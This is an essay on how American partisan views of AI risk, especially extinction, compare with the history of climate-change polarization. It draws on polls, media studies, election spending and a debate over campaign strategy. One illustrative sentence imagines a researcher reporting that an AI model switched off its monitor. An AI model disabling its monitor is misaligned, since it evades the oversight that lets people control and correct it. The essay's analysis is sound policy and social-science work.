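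The parties were nearly twice as far apart on economic inequality as on extinction. This fits Clearer Thinking's finding that inequality was the AI issue most closely linked to conservatism. But majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and eliminating many jobs, so Republicans were not dismissing AI's dangers in general.

The gap on extinction was the same size as the gap on whether AI is bad for society, so liberals may have become more worried about extinction partly because they had come to dislike AI in general. In Clearer Thinking's data, people who worried about one AI issue tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between issues. Someone who turned against AI because of data centres or layoffs might give a more pessimistic answer about human survival without having heard any new argument about it. Some of that correlation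 may exist because certain respondents choose high numbers for every survey question.

### Pace and rules

Agreement was broader on the speed of AI development. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after Coxon's post. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. They describe the concern as bipartisan.

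A concern shared by both parties can still be stronger in one of them, but even a poll the size of AP-NORC's could easily miss a modest difference. Its margin of error was 4.7 points for Republicans and 4.3 for Democrats, which makes the margin on the gap between them about 6.4 points.

Most people who want slower AI development don't want it to end. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

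Support for rules was broader still. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and only 9 percent opposed it. A majority that large must include most Republicans. If Republicans and people who lean towards the party make up 40 percent of adults, everyone else could contribute at most 60 of the 86 points. The other 26 points would have to come from Republicans, which means at least 65 percent of them supported the standards.

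The same calculation is much less informative about fear of extinction. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The overall figure could be that high even if only 33 percent of Republicans were concerned, so the party gap could be very large.

When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting autonomously. Support for safety standards therefore doesn't show that people mainly fear losing control of AI. A requirement to test models could address both dangers, which may help explain why it was more popular than any one account of the risk.

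### Falling behind China

The broad support for slowing down weakens when the question includes the possibility of another country overtaking America. In a September 2026 Politico poll, most Americans saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity but were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and potentially falling behind, according to a passage quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Many respondents, particularly Trump's voters, also prioritized keeping a lead over other countries, including China.

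To favor safety, Politico's respondents had to accept that a rival might gain an advantage, while Quinnipiac's only had to accept slower development, which might sound painless to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. The difference in results suggests that many people support a slowdown assuming it won't leave America behind.

AP-NORC asked about goals for government AI policy one at a time. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Because people could call both goals very important, these answers don't show which goal they would put first if the two conflicted. Politico's poll asked respondents to weigh the two goals against each other.

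A voter who refuses to fall behind China hasn't necessarily rejected the argument for AI risk. She may think extinction is possible but expect a Chinese company to be more reckless than an American one. She could support a slowdown if an agreement bound both countries and she trusted China to keep it. Such an agreement would not persuade someone who thinks the danger is a hoax.

### Trump and the regulators

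Democrats and Republicans differed far more over Trump's handling of AI than over whether safety should come before innovation. In *Trump and AI*, 40 percent of Republican likely voters and 4 percent of Democratic ones approved of his AI policy, a gap of 36 points. The gap on prioritizing safety was 7 points, which would be barely statistically significant if the survey had about 350 voters from each party.

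Republicans were also less enthusiastic about Trump's AI policy than about Trump. 77 percent approved of his performance as president, but 42 percent weren't sure what they thought of his AI policy. They were also divided about his priorities, with 42 percent saying he put innovation first and 28 percent saying safety. His position was a potential elite cue, but many of his supporters hadn't noticed it or hadn't made up their minds about it.

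People's views on AI regulation can also depend on who would regulate. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew Research Center asked 3,605 adults whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Fifty-four percent of Republicans trusted the United States, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. Thirty-three percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union. A Democrat might therefore want strict rules but not want Trump's officials to write them, while a Republican might accept a rule from Trump that they would see as a power grab from a Democratic president.

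Neither party has yet persuaded voters that it would handle AI better. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 51 percent of registered voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 46 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In September, a New York Times/Siena poll gave the Republicans a small edge, Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. Two weeks later, AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage.

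### Wording and political labels

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI varies enormously with the poll's wording. In polls taken within about six weeks of each other, 73 percent were concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac), 63 percent saw a real possibility that it could destroy humanity (Politico), and 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction (ABC News). One person could truthfully say yes to the first two and no to the third. The difference between 46 percent in YouGov's 2023 poll and 73 percent in Quinnipiac's therefore can't be read as a trend, and comparisons between parties are safer within a single poll.

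In April 2023, YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development, and support was similar in all three. It was 57 percent when the question included no arguments, 61 percent when it quoted the open letter calling for the pause, and 60 percent when it also quoted critics. With about 333 people per version, differences this small could be due to chance. None of the versions mentioned China, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have responded to an objection about China.

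The size of the gap also depends on whether a poll groups people by ideology or by party. YouGov's trend compares liberals with conservatives, while most of the other polls compare Democrats with Republicans, and many people in both parties call themselves moderate. Suppose, with invented shares, that 60 percent of Democrats are liberal, 75 percent of Republicans are conservative, and the rest of both parties are moderates, 48 percent of whom are concerned about extinction. With YouGov's 2026 figures for liberals and conservatives, concern would be about 56 percent among Democrats and 45 percent among Republicans, an 11-point gap, compared with 17 points between liberals and conservatives.

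YouGov's poll from early 2026 found a 9-point gap between the parties, while the later 17-point gap is between liberals and conservatives, so the two figures don't show that the divide nearly doubled in a few months. The earlier poll also asked about technology in general, which might have made people think of nuclear weapons. Other polls differ in whether they count independents who lean towards a party as members of it, as Pew and AP-NORC do.

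Conservatives also have very different reasons for their answers. The 44 percent who are concerned could include many populists who listen to Steve Bannon, while most of the tech right may be unconcerned. If concern had risen among populists and fallen among the tech right since 2023, the conservative average could have barely changed. Testing this would require polls that separate the two groups, for instance by asking conservatives how much they trust large technology companies.

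### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

Political differences over AI's economic effects predate the gap on extinction risk. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians on topics including prices, product quality and whether AI would help workers or replace them. They argue that whether politicians can use AI for partisan gain depends on whom the public expects to win and lose from it.

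The researchers sorted people by latent class analysis, which assumes that the public contains a few hidden groups, each with its own pattern of answers. Suppose half the public feels threatened by AI and half is optimistic. A threatened person has an 80 percent chance of saying AI will replace workers and, independently, an 80 percent chance of saying it will raise prices. For an optimist, each chance is 20 percent. If someone says both, the probability that they belong to the threatened group is (0.5 × 0.8²)/(0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²), or about 94 percent. In a real analysis, software estimates the groups' sizes and answer patterns at the same time.

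Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that Borwein and colleagues found four groups of people, including one that strongly supported AI and another that saw it as a major threat. People who felt threatened preferred policies to delay or stop job losses, such as heavy regulation, while optimists preferred helping workers adapt, such as through retraining. Dolan reports that these beliefs lined up with existing political preferences, which would make it easier for politicians to turn them into a partisan dispute.

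The findings appeared in 2026, but the survey dates from November 2023, according to one of the researchers, writing for Caltech. At that time, Pew's polling still showed Republicans more worried than Democrats about AI in daily life. The study is therefore evidence that people's politics were related to their economic beliefs about AI before the parties' general attitudes crossed over. It isn't direct evidence about fear of extinction, because a person who expects AI to lower prices and create jobs could still fear losing control of it.

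Left-wing hostility to AI is weaker in parts of continental Europe. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that majorities of up to 57 percent of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful, while similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers. In the British newsletter Comment is Freed, Freedman (2026) introduced *AI as the next political divide*, a guest post by the polling company Focaldata whose title places the split in the future.

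Social Europe suggests that Europeans are calmer because their countries aren't leading the race to build advanced AI and haven't yet had a wave of layoffs attributed to it. Europeans also mind data centres less. About 63 percent of Americans said having one next door would be bad news, two to three times the share in European countries. If these local experiences explain the difference, European progressives could become as hostile as American ones once data centres and layoffs reach them, whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

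## How climate change became partisan, and how AI compares

In the late 1980s Republicans and Democrats were about equally interested in climate change and worried about it. By 2026 few issues in American politics divided them more. AI had begun to follow the same path by late 2026. Democrats were preparing to campaign on it, and liberals had become more worried about it than conservatives. But Republicans had not united against regulation, and the AI industry was spending election money in both parties.

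### The opinion gap on climate

Since 2001 Gallup has asked Americans whether higher temperatures are due more to pollution from human activities or to natural changes. The table shows the share who chose pollution, as reported in Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| | 2001 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 90% | +18 points |
| Independents | 59% | 65% | +6 points |
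| Republicans | 52% | 28% | −24 points |
| Gap (Democrats minus Republicans) | 20 points | 62 points | +42 points |

The parties moved in opposite directions, and Republicans moved further. Worry about climate change also diverged. The share of Democrats who worried "a great deal" rose from an average of 49 percent between 2009 and 2016 to an average of 69 percent from 2017. Among Republicans, the average fell from 15 percent to 11 percent, with a new low of 6 percent in 2026.

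The parties are also far apart on policy. In March 2026, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, according to a Pew survey described in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). Pew has asked about this for a decade, and the gap has always been at least 51 points.

Republicans and Democrats also disagree about whether to trust news coverage of climate change. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 71 percent of Republicans thought the news exaggerated the seriousness of global warming, compared with 3 percent of Democrats.

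### How newspaper coverage changed

The longest record of American climate coverage comes from Chinn and colleagues, who used software to analyse about 62,000 articles from 11 newspapers published between 1985 and 2017. The University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax* reports that the articles mentioned scientists more often than politicians in the 1980s and 1990s, but politicians more often in the 2000s.

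The software counted words from two lists. The political list included words such as "Republican", "GOP", "conservative", "Democrat" and "liberal", and the scientific list included "scientist", "professor" and words beginning with "research". The researchers left out politicians' names because the set of prominent politicians changes over 30 years. The counts are rough. The phrase "a conservative estimate" is counted as a mention of a politician, while a story about Al Gore that doesn't include his party might add nothing to the political count.

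Maxwell and Jules Boykoff put the change much earlier. ScienceBlog reports that in their study of leading newspapers, government officials overtook scientists as the most cited source in 1989 and 1990. Both results could be right, because the Boykoffs counted the people reporters cited, including officials with no party label, while Chinn and colleagues counted party words.

Chinn and colleagues also found that the language around mentions of Republicans became more distinct over time from the language around mentions of Democrats. *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage* (Hart, Chinn and Soroka, 2020), a later study by the same team, explains the method. They took 200-word passages that mentioned only one party and deleted the party names. A program called Wordfish then placed every passage on a single scale according to its words.

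Wordfish models the expected count of word *j* in passage *i* as exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼωᵢ). α accounts for the length of the passage, ψ for how common the word is, and β for how strongly the word separates one end of the scale from the other, while ω is the passage's position on the scale. To use invented numbers, if "hoax" had a β of 1, its expected count would be e², or about 7.4, times as high in a passage at position +1 as in one of equal length at −1. The researchers measure polarization as the difference between the average position of the Republican passages and that of the Democratic ones.

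A large difference can still reflect topics more than disagreement, for instance if Republicans appear mostly in stories about coal mines and Democrats mostly in stories about wind farms.

The pandemic study also shows how quickly coverage can become political. Mentions of politicians in newspaper stories about COVID-19 rose substantially between 6 and 13 March 2020 and stayed high, averaging 1.59 per article through late May. Climate coverage had taken many years to reach 1.33 mentions per article. Network television had no similar jump and mentioned scientists at least as often as politicians.

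### False balance and cable news

Reporters who give two sides equal space can mislead readers if nearly all the experts are on one side. The Boykoffs argued that this habit, often called false balance, made climate scientists look divided when they largely agreed. According to ScienceBlog, they also found that 78 percent of articles from 1988 to 2002 gave balanced coverage of whether action on global warming should be cautious or urgent, voluntary or mandatory. This finding is weaker evidence of bias, because scientists can establish the cause of warming but have no special authority over whether a country should tax carbon.

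False balance about the cause of climate change later became rare. Lab Manager's *Majority of Climate Change News Coverage Now Accurate* describes a study of nearly 5,000 newspaper articles from 2005 to 2019, nine out of ten of which accurately reported the human contribution to warming. The newspapers came from the United States, Britain, New Zealand, Australia and Canada, according to CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado Boulder.

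Republicans were nevertheless much less likely to accept that humans are causing climate change in 2026 than in 2001. False balance in newspapers may have helped start the divide, but it doesn't explain well why the divide kept growing. Many Republicans may not have read the newspapers whose coverage improved.

Cable news is another possible cause. People who rely on conservative media tend to be more sceptical about climate change than people who rely on centrist media, but sceptics may also choose channels that agree with them.

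Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared doubt about climate change with doubt about evolution, two subjects on which scientists agree. Among conservatives, exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of doubt about climate change but had no influence on doubt about evolution. Greater distrust of scientists among conservatives who followed the news should have made them more doubtful about both. Tesler concludes that what prominent people say in the news drives much of the doubt about climate change. Comparisons over time and between countries, along with an experiment, supported this conclusion.

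### Three explanations for the divide

The best-known explanation is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks worked together for decades to cast doubt on climate science and build opposition to regulation. Republican voters were receptive because they were more likely to live and work in places that depended on coal, oil and gas.

A second explanation is that voters take cues from political parties. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that voters rely on these cues because few can judge climate science for themselves. People can also react against cues from the other party.

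*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) found that reaction against the other party was especially important in shaping climate scepticism. The study combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism, annual from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001, and compared it with an automated analysis of news coverage. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. The paper suggests that Republicans became more sceptical partly because they kept seeing Democrats champion the issue.

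The polling data alone can't establish this. Democrats probably spoke most about climate change when Congress was considering a bill, which was also when industry groups and Republicans had most reason to attack it. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited online. The experiment provides better evidence of cause, though it is limited by testing only a single exposure to the cues.

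The third explanation is that many conservatives disliked the proposed policies and so became reluctant to accept the problem. Psychologists call this solution aversion. Someone who believes that accepting climate science means accepting carbon taxes and stricter regulation has a reason to look for faults in the science. Solution aversion alone doesn't explain the timing well, since Republicans also disliked taxes and regulation in 2001, when most of them accepted that people were warming the planet.

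The three explanations are compatible. For example, a think tank could give a senator an argument, the senator could repeat it on television, and viewers who already opposed carbon taxes could find it convincing.

### Four tests for AI

Each explanation suggests something to look for in the politics of AI. The table lists four tests, with climate change as the benchmark.

| Test | What happened with climate change |
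|---|---|
| Do politicians displace scientists in coverage? | Newspapers mentioned politicians more than scientists from the 2000s |
| Do the parties' language and positions diverge? | Party language grew more distinct, and the main climate law of 2022 passed without a Republican vote |
| Do industry and donors line up with one party? | Fossil fuel interests worked mostly with conservatives |
| Does the public gap widen? | It grew from 20 to 62 points in 25 years |

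The first two tests check for conditions in which party cues could work, the third checks for a source of organized doubt, and the fourth measures the outcome. Solution aversion would appear as a growing link between what people want done about AI and whether they believe it is dangerous.

### Politicians and researchers in AI coverage

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often politicians and scientists appear in news about extinction risk from AI. Coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation suggests that researchers still started the story, but politicians joined it within days.

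The word lists that worked for climate change coverage would give misleading results for AI. Suppose a news story about the invented company Halden AI reads: "A Halden researcher said the model had switched off its monitor. Ted Cruz called for hearings." The lists would count one scientist but no politician, because the story doesn't mention Cruz's party. They would also treat the researcher like a university professor, even though the researcher works for the company that made the model.

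A fair count of sources would list people who run or work for AI companies separately from politicians and independent scientists. Company sources may have displaced independent scientists in news coverage long before politicians could have. In the British coverage of AI that Brennen and Nielsen studied in 2018, industry already supplied more sources than universities.

### Democratic plans and Republican divisions

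Democrats who might run for president in 2028 talked about technology far more as 2026 went on. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports an analysis of nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases by 21 possible contenders and their offices. Between January and mid-October, mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the press releases, where technology became the second most common topic, after jobs and the economy.

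The contenders include Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed California's main AI safety bill two years earlier, along with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Kamala Harris, Pete Buttigieg and Jon Ossoff. Rishi Bharwani of Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation, told Mills and Curi that Democrats were "taking a meaningful advantage" on an issue that either party could once have claimed.

Reset Tech commissioned the analysis and has an interest in showing that regulation wins votes. The figures cover only Democrats, so they can't show whether Republicans' mentions rose less, or rose at all. "Technology" is also much broader than catastrophic risk. The releases concentrated on data centres and on banning phones in schools, which a politician could campaign on without mentioning extinction.

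Some Democratic proposals address catastrophic risk. Mills and Curi list proposals to make companies disclose more about their models and build in kill switches. Other proposals are about money, such as a draft resolution by House Democrats against bailing out AI companies if their share prices collapse. If Democrats combine all these complaints into one campaign against the AI industry, a Republican voter who would have supported safety testing on its own might come to see it as part of a Democratic programme.

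Republicans are divided over AI. Trump has embraced the industry, but many Republican voters are worried about it, and some Republican politicians, such as Ron DeSantis, have moved away from Trump's position. Climate change divides Republicans much less, because their leaders and voters now mostly share the same doubts about it.

In September, Wilkins (2026) argued in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry* that neither party was willing to use the public's mistrust of AI companies. Six weeks later, Mills and Curi described Democrats as using that mistrust. Democrats may have become bolder in between, but posting criticism of data centres is also much easier than voting for a law that the industry opposes. By the end of October, New York was the only state that had passed a moratorium on data centres.

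There is some evidence of agreement on AI in Congress, but it may not last. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against stopping states from regulating AI. That vote resembles one on climate change in July 1997, when senators voted 95–0 against signing any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. Senators of both parties agreed on what they opposed in 1997, but they later divided over what to do instead. The senators who defended state AI laws also had various reasons for doing so, and they might not agree on a federal law.

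The parties can also use different kinds of argument before they take fixed positions. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) found that in congressional speeches on climate change between 1996 and 2015, Democrats emphasized the weight of scientific evidence, while Republicans relied more on anecdotes and storytelling. A similar analysis of speeches about AI could show whether Democrats have started to argue from researchers' warnings while Republicans tell stories about families and jobs. This would matter because voters who distrust experts might ignore arguments based on researchers' warnings even if they shared the concern.

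### Where the AI industry's money goes

The AI industry has spent heavily on elections, but it has not backed one party the way fossil fuel interests backed Republicans. In August 2025, supporters of light regulation launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It began with more than $100 million from backers including Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and planned to support candidates in both parties.

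In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which works with both parties and supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry's election money therefore went to both sides of the argument over regulation, and each side tried to win over both Republicans and Democrats.

Such spending could keep both parties divided, since a candidate in either party can expect help from one group and attacks from the other. It could also make politicians in both parties avoid the subject. Wilkins quotes a complaint that the industry's side spends "huge amounts of money on defeating anybody who wants legislative regulation". If that reputation spreads, a few expensive defeats could discourage many other candidates from taking up the issue, which would make it less partisan but also leave AI with less regulation.

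This pattern could change quickly. Andreessen supports Trump, whose administration has clashed repeatedly with Anthropic. If opponents of regulation moved their money to Republicans and Anthropic's allies moved theirs to Democrats, AI would meet the third test even though the industry remained divided. The clearest evidence would be each group's spending in general elections, where it has to choose between the parties, rather than in primaries, where it can support friendly candidates in both parties.

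### How the public gaps compare

In 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity was 17 points higher than the share of conservatives, close to the 20-point gap between the parties on the cause of global warming in 2001. The AI gap also opened faster. It shifted by 20 points in three years, while the climate gap grew by 42 points in 25 years. But the AI question was about worry and the climate question was about a scientific fact, and a three-year trend may not continue.

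Republicans' views on AI have also not followed the same course as their views on climate change. The share who accepted that humans cause climate change fell by almost half, while conservatives were about as worried about extinction from AI in 2026 as in 2023. If Merkley and Stecula's account also holds for AI, Republicans' worry should fall as Democrats take up the issue. Most Democratic contenders began to emphasize technology only in 2026, so polls of Republicans in 2027 and 2028 should show better than the polls so far whether AI is following climate change.

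The partisan gaps on climate and AI differ most on policy. Democrats and Republicans were 56 points apart on whether the government should do more about climate change, but only 7 points apart on whether AI safety matters more than innovation. Wilkins cites a Politico poll in which respondents imagined they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Sixty-six percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans said they would stop. Respondents said only what they would do after seeing those signs, though Wilkins concludes that most people would end the whole AI buildout.

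*AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* (Mihm, 2026) describes a "shared hatred" of data centres as a rare point of agreement between the parties, but the 2026 Gallup poll partly contradicts this. Miami Herald (2026) reports that 46 percent of Americans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres, slightly more than the 44 percent who worried that much about climate change. More than half of Democrats worried a great deal about the data centres' impact, compared with at most 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans who object to a data centre may be thinking of noise, electricity bills or farmland more than the environment.

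### Where the comparison with climate change breaks down

AI companies have issued many of the warnings about their own products, whereas fossil fuel companies spent years disputing warnings about theirs. When the head of Anthropic asks for a slowdown, politicians have a harder time dismissing the danger as an invention of people who hate business. But the companies' involvement also gives people in either party a reason to reject the warnings without rejecting science, since critics on the left suspect the warnings are advertising and critics on the right suspect they are an attempt at regulatory capture.

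Experts also disagree more about AI than about climate change. Climate scientists can measure past warming and largely agree on its cause, while AI researchers are predicting what systems that don't yet exist might do. A report that quotes one researcher who fears extinction and another who doesn't may accurately describe expert opinion. False balance is therefore a much weaker criticism of AI coverage, unless a reporter gives a reckless guess the same weight as a careful argument.

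Both parties contain people who want to slow AI and people who want to speed it up. This is the most encouraging difference from climate change for anyone who hopes to avoid a partisan split, but it may not last, because climate politics once looked similar. In the 1990s and early 2000s, many states passed laws to promote clean energy, often with Republican support. Newt Gingrich, who led House Republicans in the 1990s, had been a member of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. As late as 2009, more than one in six House Democrats voted against their party's main climate bill, which passed only because a few Republicans supported it.

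The economic geography of AI differs from that of fossil fuels, though. Coal, oil and gas jobs are concentrated in Republican areas, which gave the party's politicians a lasting reason to oppose climate policy. AI companies employ most of their staff in heavily Democratic cities, while data centres and possible job losses are spread much more widely. Republican politicians therefore have less reason to defend the AI industry to protect their voters' jobs, and some represent people who fear losing work to AI.

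### Whether AI safety campaigners should avoid partisanship

Many people who work on AI safety believe they should keep the issue out of party politics. They point out that environmental protection had bipartisan support in the United States until the 1980s and still has cross-party support in some European and Asian democracies. If partisanship isn't inevitable, it must result partly from choices, including campaigners' choices of allies. Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks may deserve more of the blame, but campaigners can change only their own behaviour.

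On this view, partisanship didn't make the environmental movement's cause more popular, and it made laws harder to pass. Presidents relied instead on executive action, which their successors could reverse. Its proponents say AI safety is still new enough that many voters are undecided, so campaigners should recruit conservatives, religious groups and others who differ from the people already involved. Some also advise keeping a polite distance from campaigns about bias in AI, which many conservatives associate with the left.

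Supporters of this approach often cite the protection of the ozone layer as a success. In 1987, when Ronald Reagan was president, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were damaging it. Clear evidence of damage, technical solutions and cooperation from industry helped them reach that agreement. But manufacturers could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply. A halt to advanced AI would cost companies far more, so a non-partisan campaign could still face determined opposition.

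The environmental case also can't show how much campaigners' choices mattered. The American parties moved apart on many issues over the same decades, including some on which campaigners behaved differently. Even a neutral movement might have lost Republican support once climate policy threatened major industries in Republican states.

*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), posted on the web forum LessWrong on 30 November, gives the opposite advice. It argues that adopting a popular cause makes a politician look better without making the cause look worse. Trump retreated on tariffs and on his administration's operation in Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular and the criticism was hurting him. When Bernie Sanders opposed the police surveillance cameras made by Flock, many people on the right agreed with him while still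 saying they disliked him.

According to garrison, Trump may be the only person who could bring about a pause in advanced AI development, and he will probably be president for two more years. Persuading him would require making the issue far more prominent, and many of the largest audiences belong to partisan politicians and broadcasters. In the post, garrison doesn't recommend abandoning conservatives and also favours funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk, arguing that few would refuse money because the donor also supported the other side.

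Climate change is a difficult case for this argument. In 2001, majorities of both parties accepted that humans were causing it, yet Republican acceptance fell as Democrats became more closely identified with the issue. One possible answer is that people accepted the science without caring much about it or wanting a particular policy, whereas large majorities now support safety rules for AI companies. But support in polls can shrink once voters hear which party proposed an idea and what it would cost.

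Investor pressure also makes the tariff example less similar to a halt in AI development. Financial markets fell sharply after Trump announced his tariffs, so investors and his political opponents were pushing him in the same direction. A halt would probably make markets fall, so investors would push him to refuse. The post acknowledges that getting Trump to do something he expects to hurt the stock market would be extremely difficult.

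The two sides disagree partly about how much time is left. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two or three years may accept a more hostile Republican Party later in exchange for pressure on Trump now. Someone who expects the problem to last for decades has more reason to protect support in both parties, because any limits would have to survive several changes of government. New presidents reversed much of their predecessors' climate policy after the 2016, 2020 and 2024 elections, and an AI pause that depended on one president's order could end the same way.
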